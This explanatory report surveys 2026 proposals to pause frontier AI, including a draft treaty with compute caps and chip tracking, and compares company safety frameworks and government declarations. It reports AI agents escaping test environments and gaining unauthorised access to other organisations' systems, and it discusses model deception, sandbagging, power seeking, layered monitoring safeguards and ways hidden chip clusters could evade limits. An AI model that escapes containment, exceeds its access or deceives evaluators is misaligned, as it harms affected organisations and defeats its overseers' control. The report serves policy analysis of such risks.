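Legislators could meet most of these conditions without a scientific breakthrough, so this moratorium might be shorter than a ban on superintelligence, even though it would cover far more. The signatories also have different concerns. They mention extinction but focus on fraud, surveillance, lost entry-level jobs and the concentration of wealth, which they regard as harms AI is already causing.

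Other appeals are less detailed. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a two-sentence petition led by popular online video creators, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. The Nobel laureates' Rome Declaration calls for a treaty against the reckless use of AI in nuclear command and launch systems, according to the Arms Control Association.

### Employees ask for the means to slow down

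In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees building AI asked the US government to back international work on tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, because society "may need the option to buy time". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so Euronews' headline, *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026), is misleading.

In comments added in a personal capacity, signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* expressed quite different views on a slowdown. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would make the possible need for coordination widely known, and he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the developer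 Safe Superintelligence, warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. The 1,386 signatures therefore can't all be counted as support for a slowdown. They are still striking because the signatories include Amodei as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, all of whom have an obvious commercial interest in moving fast.

Amodei went further on 12 September 2026 in a similarly titled essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that the industry should slow down, and that another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly supported him, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). Anthropic committed to only the first part of his three-part plan, giving outside evaluators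 permanent, employee-level access to its systems, according to TechRadar's *Why experts question the validity of an AI slowdown* (2026). This access lets outsiders see more of the company's work but does not slow development.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most developed proposal for a halt comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades.

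Scher and colleagues argue that developers are unlikely to learn how to align a superintelligence, meaning to give it goals compatible with human interests, before somebody builds one. Training automatically sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers in an AI model, and nobody can edit those numbers by hand to give the model a particular goal. Developers also can't reliably do much easier things, such as stopping models from lying to users, exploiting loopholes in their tasks or answering forbidden questions when someone phrases them cleverly. If the first superintelligence escaped human control, developers might not get another chance to align one.

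They add that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere require strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They think licensing would not be enough, because regulators don't know how to align a superintelligence either.

They also argue that one country can't do this alone. They estimate that an American pause would buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, developers in other countries would probably catch up in a couple of years.

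The treaty would mainly control the computing power used to train models, which developers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the proposed limit. Companies could keep running the models they already have.

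To enforce this, the coalition would find and track the specialised chips that AI training requires. Intelligence agencies and police would look for them through supply records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips to check whether owners were training new models or running existing ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips might later do some of this checking. The coalition would also ban some research, because better algorithms would let people build more capable models with the same number of operations.

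### How well do the premises hold up?

The estimates of extinction risk are weak evidence. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task. All of the respondents were guessing about machines that did not exist, and experts have no record of successful predictions on this question. But the argument for a halt doesn't really depend on the 10% figure, because even a 1% risk of extinction would be far larger than the risks that the nuclear industry guards against.

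The premise about alignment has more support, though it is uncertain what today's failures imply about future models. A model that answers a forbidden question shows that its developer lacks fine control over it, but not that a much more capable model would try to take power. In a more worrying incident in 2026, OpenAI agents working on their own escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into another company's systems, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The escape proves that containment can fail. It isn't evidence that the agents had a lasting goal of their own, because agents can break out while pursuing the task their testers gave them.

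Bengio told a UN meeting in September 2026 that serious risk requires a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it and an environment that lets the system act. He said it is "almost certain" that some AIs will be able to get through human defences if capabilities keep growing and researchers don't solve alignment (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, 2026). If he is right, monitoring and cybersecurity can't replace alignment. He left open whether researchers will solve alignment in time. Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic about this than many people in the field.

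The numbers for chips are easier to check. Running continuously at half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, the upper limit, so one hidden group of that size is no great threat. Ten such groups working together could reach the limit in about ten weeks. Their chips would be worth about $5 million, which many companies and every government could afford. That is still only a quarter of the computing power that went into DeepSeek-R1, so the limit leaves a wide margin for cheating.

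Better algorithms would shrink that margin every year, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, so their plan also restricts research. Those restrictions look like the weakest part of the plan, because a few people working on algorithms are much harder to detect than a large data centre, which uses a great deal of electricity. The treaty would also let existing models keep running, which makes the restrictions harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before AI systems could automate AI research, but by July 2026, according to the employees' statement, the leading companies believed that they could be close to automating it. If they are right, the models left running could do much of the forbidden research, and inspectors would have to distinguish it from ordinary use of the same chips. Scher and colleagues thought that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments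 adopted it at once, but warned that progress could make it less effective, as a year of rapid progress probably has.

### Verification and rivalry

Supporters of a halt take the objection about verification most seriously. The company employees conceded that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of frontier AI development. According to Fortune (2026), these tools would have to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Brakel wants governments to invest in verification technology built into hardware, so that the United States and China can make a deal later. Scher and colleagues reply that inspectors could begin with physical checks, and that waiting is risky because chips will spread and become harder to find. On balance, the objection is strong against an immediate, complete halt, especially one that covers research, but weak against preparing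 for a halt or limiting the very largest training runs.

Trump objects that a slowdown would let China catch up. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar. His worry is reasonable if only the United States pauses, and the draft treaty's estimate of six months supports it. The objection is much weaker against a verified agreement that binds both countries, which is why some experts have proposed a deal modelled on nuclear arms control. Scher and colleagues admit that even such an agreement would cede the United States' technological lead, so a president who values that lead for its own sake could understand the treaty and still reject it. John Strand, who owns an American security company, doubts that restrictions can hold until the two governments and the major labs are "all sitting at the same table".

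Chinese officials see the calls as part of an American strategy. After Amodei's September essay, Beijing described the talk of a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance. Amodei had given them some grounds for this by writing that a Chinese lead in AI would put the United States and everyone else in "grave danger", and Beijing is unlikely to trust a slowdown proposed by someone who describes its success as a danger. The Decoder, a Western outlet, had read an earlier essay of his in much the same way in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

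The objection applies to some proposals more than others. Scher and colleagues propose giving China one of the first two seats on the council that would run the agreement, and letting each country independently verify the other's compliance. Chinese scientists have also signed the Global Call and several statements of the International Dialogues. The American president opposes a slowdown too, so it is hard to see a slowdown as his government's strategy, whatever the companies intend.

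### Who would benefit, and what would people lose?

A halt could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, calls the executives who want a pause "self-interested billionaires" in the group's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Greer still takes their warnings seriously and wants strict regulation that holds companies accountable for the harm they do. Brakel welcomed the executives' offer of on-site inspectors but insisted that governments must not shield the companies from liability in return.

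Under the draft treaty, a company that trained a large model before the deadline could keep selling it, while a newcomer could not train anything comparable. Today's leaders would therefore face few new competitors for as long as the treaty lasted, perhaps decades. The proposed moratorium would avoid this problem by stopping the leaders' sales too, but their customers would lose useful products. A treaty could perhaps address the problem by controlling prices or requiring companies to license existing models to rivals.

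A halt would also delay AI's benefits. Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind and a signatory of the employees' statement, expects AI to help cure diseases. If he is right, a long halt would mean the deaths of people whom a more advanced system could have saved. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities", but reply that people would keep the benefits of current models and that racing towards superintelligence is riskier. Extinction would also prevent people from benefiting from the cures, so their reply holds if the risk is large and a halt really reduces it. Decades of delay are much harder to justify for someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand. The year or two that Amodei has in mind would sacrifice far fewer benefits, but may not be long enough to solve alignment.

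### How governments answered

On 16 September 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026). Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe.

National leaders asked for less. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared on 21 September with signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the number of countries had risen to 21 a day later, and more leaders joined that week. The leaders agreed with much of what the campaigners had been saying. They wrote that AI systems had recently got round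 testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks.

They asked developers for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to judge the risks. They didn't promise to pass laws requiring the testing, ask for a halt, or specify what a company should do with a model that fails its tests. They asked UN member states to "explore creating" an institution that could, among other things, convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold. Such a meeting might lead to a halt, but the text doesn't require one. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when Stanciuc counted, so the governments with the most influence over frontier developers were missing.

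Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November 2026, along with six other states and nine companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI among the companies. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI, which signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, are not on the list, and neither is any Chinese developer.

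Developers who signed in Paris made firmer promises than the September call had asked for. They promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a qualification that gives them wide discretion. All the signatories, including governments, also committed to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. The strength of that commitment depends on the standards, which many countries don't yet have.

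The developers' promise on shutdowns comes closest to a halt. They promised to build mechanisms to shut down the operation of models within their control, "including during training and internal use", and gave restrictions, pauses and shutdowns as examples. Unlike a promise about public release, this would cover a model that a company uses only to automate its own research. However, the developers did not say when they would use the mechanisms or name a level of risk that would require them to stop. The Seoul commitments are stronger in this respect because they tie a halt to the companies' own thresholds. The limit to models "within their control" also excludes copies of open-weight models that other people run, although the developers acknowledged the danger of people removing safeguards from such models.

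Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would "encourage it, not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His administration had set up a voluntary framework for the secure deployment of frontier models. In the same debate, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, asked for the capacity to audit models instead of depending on a few private companies, but acknowledged that the race was already under way. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China.

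## What have companies promised to do when a model is too dangerous?

Sixteen AI companies made the industry's most explicit promise to halt a dangerous model when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, more than two years before national leaders made their appeals in September 2026. The leading developers have since interpreted that promise quite differently in their own frameworks.

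### The Seoul commitments

Nine of the sixteen companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. According to the index of company policies in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. DeepSeek is not among the twenty.

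The signatories promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models, to be accountable for doing so, and to be suitably open with outsiders, including governments. Nearly all the detail, including the promise to halt, comes under the first of these three outcomes.

Each company has to set thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and monitor how close its models come to them. It also has to explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose such a risk. Its home government should have some input "as appropriate", according to the copy of the text kept by AGORA. Companies can define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of the risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model. This flexibility probably made it easier for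 such different companies to sign, but it also means a risk one company calls intolerable may be acceptable to another.

The companies promised not to develop a model further or deploy it unless they judge that the risk remaining after safeguards will stay below their thresholds. In the extreme case, where no safeguards can keep the risk that low, they promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. Donelan's summary at the time mentioned only withholding a release, which understated what the companies had agreed to. The companies didn't mention internal use separately, so the promise covers it only if a company counts use by its own staff as deployment.

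The timing of risk assessments is a bigger weakness. The companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model, but to assess them before and during training only "as appropriate". If a company doesn't test a model properly until training ends, it is too late to stop the training.

For the second outcome, companies agreed to assign people and enough resources to carry out the commitments. For the third, they agreed to publish what they are doing, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Even then, they should give the details to trusted bodies such as their home governments. They also agreed to explain how outsiders, "if at all", help to assess their models and their adherence to their frameworks. A company could meet that requirement by explaining that no outsiders are involved, although the signatories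 separately committed to external red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave.

Bengio welcomed the promise but wanted regulation to back it up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. When the magazine asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Two years later, Bengio and the other signatories of the London dialogue were still asking for legally binding commitments, in this case thresholds on cyberattack abilities.

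The companies had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish frameworks showing how they would keep these promises. Most did, though METR lists six signatories that had not, including Mistral and Zhipu.

### How a frontier safety framework works

Most frameworks follow roughly the same seven steps. They are easiest to see with a single risk, such as help with biological weapons.

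1. **Choose the risks.** The company writes down the ways in which its models could lead to severe harm. Biological weapons are on almost every list, but the rest varies. In the survey that METR updated in December 2025, Google DeepMind's list also includes harmful manipulation and misaligned models, whereas Meta's has only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. A company makes no promise to stop over a risk that it leaves out.
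2. **Set thresholds.** OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is a model that gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The date matters because it precedes ChatGPT. If the company compared each model with the previous one, the extra help might look small every time, even as the total grew large.
3. **Test the model.** In an uplift trial, some participants work on a task with the model and others without it, and the testers compare how well they do. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic combined such trials with tests of whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and with a public set of biology questions.
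4. **Compare the results with the threshold.** This is often a judgement call. OpenAI described early versions of its deep research tool, without safeguards, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Someone had to decide on which side of the threshold that put the tool.
5. **Add safeguards.** Anthropic described a plan with four layers in October 2024. Access controls adjust the protections to the customer. Small AI models called classifiers read questions and answers as they appear and block dangerous ones. Slower monitoring looks for anything the classifiers missed, with a cheap model passing suspicious conversations to a stronger one. Finally, staff respond quickly when someone finds a new way round the defences. Nearly all companies also promise to protect the model's weights against theft.
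6. **Decide.** The company's leaders judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They can release the model, restrict it, delay it or stop work on it.
7. **Report.** The company publishes its findings, usually in a system card. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which cover its models as a group and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

Outsiders who see the same evidence can reach a different conclusion at the fourth step. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR saw a private version of the report and a good deal of unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could remove non-public information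 from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

Under the procedure, a company halts only at the sixth step, if the safeguards from the fifth step are not good enough. A company confident in its safeguards could therefore follow its framework for years without ever halting, even as its models become more capable.

### The terms at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The terms given here for the other companies are as of December 2025, when METR updated its survey. Those companies' policies all allow for revisions, so some of the wording may have changed since.

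| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds that can lead to a stop | Automated AI research, if certain conditions about competitors also hold | "High" and "Critical" in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Critical Capability Levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment |
| Training | Delay, under those conditions | Stop at Critical | Stop if safeguards are inadequate |
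| Internal use | Delay, as part of development and deployment | Safeguards needed at Critical | Safety review of large-scale use at advanced AI-research levels |
| Release | Delay, under the same conditions | Withhold from High upwards until safeguards are sufficient | Withhold until safeguards are adequate |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trustees | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

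**Anthropic**'s *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It makes this distinction for all four of its thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems in a position to carry out serious sabotage, and automated research.

For models that cross its threshold for new weapons, Anthropic promises less than it recommends for the industry as a whole. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists who could otherwise design such a weapon. Anthropic promises to protect such a model at least as well as it already protects those that could help novices. It recommends that all developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers won't become significantly more likely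 to cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing the model. This would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale devised by RAND, an American research institute. Anthropic aims to follow its recommendations but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to what it calls "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research, so neither weapons threshold comes with a promise to stop. Anthropic will consider the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider it met if AI progress has become, or Anthropic expects it to become, twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

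Twice as fast means two years of progress in one. Suppose a developer normally uses three times as much computing power each year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold increase overall. At double the pace, the increase in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81 times. This takes much more than doubling each researcher's productivity, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. Anthropic also requires the pace to be double the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant AI help. If AI only keeps progress from slowing down, the threshold isn't met, even if research would be far slower without it.

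Even then, Anthropic promises a delay in only two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has built or will soon build a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

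Anthropic has not promised to delay if a competitor is close behind and careless, or if Anthropic cannot tell what its competitors are doing, which it admits will often be the case. In a close race between secretive companies, one of these two situations seems much more likely than either of those in the list.

Anthropic defends this by pointing to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not happened when it wrote the policy. The argument is reasonable for weapons, since withholding Claude does little good if criminals can use a similar model from someone else. It is less convincing for sabotage by an AI system inside Anthropic, because the company could remove that danger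 by no longer using the system, whatever its competitors did, although it might then fall behind.

In a filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the automated-research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Its policy does not require a delay for that reason alone, because one of the two conditions about competitors would also have to hold.

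Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decisions on development and deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps choose the board. But the board and the trust must both approve a decision to go ahead if it is justified largely by the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models. This is a useful check because a company under commercial pressure would be tempted to make that argument.

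Anthropic also writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but outsiders can't hold it to a promise to consider a pause. It may still add to its policy on stopping dangerous models. In October 2026 it announced plans for a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

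**OpenAI** ties its promise to stop more directly to a model's abilities. It does not deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Training can continue in the meantime, but the model needs suitable security. A model reaches the Critical level in biology if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. At that level, OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards during development, and it calls for the company to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

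Unlike Anthropic's promises, OpenAI's do not depend on the company first establishing what its competitors are doing. The main uncertainty is the word "sufficiently", which lets OpenAI decide how much risk is too much. The High rule also does not stop OpenAI's staff from using a model that speeds up the company's own research.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviews and approves descriptions of how a model might cause severe harm. It also advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, but the company's leaders make the final decision and can overrule it.

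**Google DeepMind** first identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm. A Critical Capability Level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause harm in one of these ways. For weapons of mass destruction, a model reaches the first level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Since expected harm depends on both how likely an attack is and how bad it would be, a small increase in the chance of a very deadly attack could be enough.

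Google DeepMind's framework includes conditions for halting both development and deployment, according to METR. When a model reaches one of the framework's capability levels, the company first assesses whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, so work does not stop automatically. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, extended safety reviews beyond public launches to large-scale internal use of models at the advanced levels for AI research, which a promise covering only releases would miss. But as at the other two companies, insiders decide whether the evidence is good enough.

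### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Meta firmly promises to stop development, but only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios it has identified. In one scenario, small groups with low or moderate skills become able to carry out complex laboratory procedures consistently. If a competitor's public model already gave them the same help, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable anything. Meta's promise therefore also depends on what competitors do, though less obviously than Anthropic's does. Automated AI research was not on Meta's list of risks in December 2025, so a model that could replace Meta's researchers would not by itself have triggered a stop.

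Microsoft rates models as low, medium, high or critical for each risk, and has conditions for halting both development and deployment. The same label can mean different things at Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft rates a model as critical if it makes it significantly easier for a low-skilled person to make and use a known weapon, while OpenAI would rate roughly the same ability as high. Someone who compared only the ratings in the companies' reports could easily mistake Microsoft's model for the more dangerous one.

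xAI relies heavily on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions with numerical scores, to measure the risks of misuse and loss of control. Outsiders can check a score more easily than a panel's judgement, provided they have the questions and access to the model. The drawback is that a benchmark covers only what its questions ask about, so a model can score well and still be dangerous in some other way. In METR's comparison, xAI has conditions for holding back a release but none for halting development.

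### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new voluntary agreement with Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Other reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump had told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in Seoul, were not among the six.

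The agreement followed several incidents in which AI models had broken out of their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control:

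1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal checking team.** These employees check that the controls and monitoring work as intended and that the company fixes any problems they find.
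3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator.** The auditor assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **An independent committee of the board.** Its members receive reports from everyone involved in the first three layers, and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

The third and fourth points go further than the Seoul text. In Seoul, the companies committed to external red-teaming but left open whether outsiders would assess their risks or check that they followed their frameworks, and they did not mention boards. A board committee that hears directly from an auditor may learn about problems that managers would rather not pass on. But an auditor who checks whether controls work as the company intended may not ask whether those controls are sufficient, so a developer with modest controls that work well could pass.

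Trump called the agreement "morally binding", which in practice means that the companies gave their word in public and would look bad if they broke it. Duball reported that the White House had announced no way to enforce the commitments, and the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. He didn't mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead consumers. He was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but did not say who might sit on it.

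Amodei stressed that the agreement was only "a start", a phrase Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also used. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers could reduce the risks.

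None of the four points is a promise to stop. The companies did not set a level of risk that they would refuse to accept, or agree to withhold a model that fails an audit. The closest commitment was to fix problems, which a company could often do while continuing to train and sell the model. All six had already signed the Seoul commitments, so their promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks formally still applies. But none of the four points has the new auditors check whether the companies keep that promise.

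## How closely do company frameworks match the experts' recommendations?

Company frameworks come closest to the experts' recommendations on weapons and cyberattacks. They are much further away on power seeking, deception, and whether anyone outside the company has a veto. This comparison uses Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and, for the other companies, mainly the texts METR collected in December 2025. Some of those texts may have changed since, but OpenAI was still using the same cyber threshold in August 2026, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

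### The five Beijing red lines

In the table, "yes" means that a model that crossed the red line would almost certainly also reach one of the company's thresholds. The company could then continue once its safeguards were good enough, whereas the red line, on a plain reading, prohibits such a model. "Research only" means that the company studies the ability but has set no threshold for it. The first Beijing line takes up two rows because the frameworks treat its two halves differently.

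| Red line | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Self-replication | No | Research only | No | No | No |
| Power seeking | Partly | Research only | Partly | No | No |
| Weapons | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological | Yes | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
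| Deception | Partly | Research only | Partly | No | Partly |

**Self-improvement and replication.** A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement if it does AI research better than any human scientist, or if it lets the company sustain five times its 2024 pace of progress for several months. Google DeepMind has a threshold for a model that can replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. Either threshold would cover a system that improves itself without human help. Both would also cover a system whose every step an engineer had approved, which the Beijing line might allow, so the companies' thresholds are broader in this respect.

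The frameworks cover replication much less. Of the policies METR compared, only the one from Magic, a small developer of coding models, has a specific threshold for it. Magic's threshold is a model that could support itself through cybercrime and use the proceeds to make any number of copies of itself. Anthropic also had a threshold until October 2024, when it replaced it with a checkpoint for further testing because it had decided that the abilities in question did not require stronger safeguards.

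**Power seeking.** None of the five companies has a threshold specifically for power seeking, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names it as a possible source of loss of control. Google DeepMind comes close with two levels of "instrumental reasoning". At the lower level, a model understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that Google could not rule out that it would undermine human control without safeguards. At the higher level, Google could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's written reasoning. But Google calls these levels illustrative, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that the company has not said how much of this risk it would accept. Anthropic's sabotage threshold is firmer, but a system that quietly gathered money or influence without sabotaging anything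 might not reach it.

**Weapons.** The Beijing line covers all weapons of mass destruction. All five companies have a threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but only Google DeepMind has a threshold that clearly includes nuclear weapons. Microsoft and Amazon, which are not among the five, also have one. Anthropic's policy covered nuclear and radiological weapons in 2025, but the thresholds in its current version do not mention them.

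The companies also measure different things. Amazon compares a model's help with what other public research and tools offer, so its threshold would seem to rise as those tools improve. Before releasing a model, xAI requires it to answer fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions. A model capable of explaining how to make a nerve agent could still pass by refusing to do so.

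**Cyberattacks.** OpenAI's Critical threshold is the best match in the comparison. It covers attacks on well-protected systems "without human intervention". Meta's threshold is similar. Google DeepMind's covers help for human attackers instead, but a model that can attack on its own would give that help to anyone who ran it.

Anthropic is a surprising exception, because its July 2026 policy has no cyber threshold. In 2025 it listed cyberattacks as a subject for investigation. Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents, and California's law covers some cyberattacks, so the company may still address them in practice. xAI relied on its models' refusals because outside tests had found the models less able than a human professional.

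**Deception.** Google's and Anthropic's thresholds for loss of control partly cover the experts' line on deception, since a stealthy or sabotaging model would have to deceive someone. Only xAI sets a numerical limit. It accepts a model that lies in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it knows under pressure. That limit is lenient, and lying in such a test is different from misleading regulators about one's own dangerous abilities. OpenAI lists sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests, as a subject for research. These gaps also weaken the weapons and cyber thresholds, because companies rely on tests to apply them.

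### The Venice procedure

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) presents its safety procedure as building on the companies' own policies, so some overlap is expected. For example, OpenAI's High level works much like an early-warning threshold below its Critical level. The procedure and the policies differ mostly in who has to convince whom that a model is safe.

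The Venice signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who must demonstrate to national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines. Most company frameworks require such a demonstration only after a test shows a problem, and then only to the company's own executives. In October 2024 Anthropic moved some way towards the signatories' position by requiring its staff to argue that a model was far enough below the thresholds, though still only to an internal audience.

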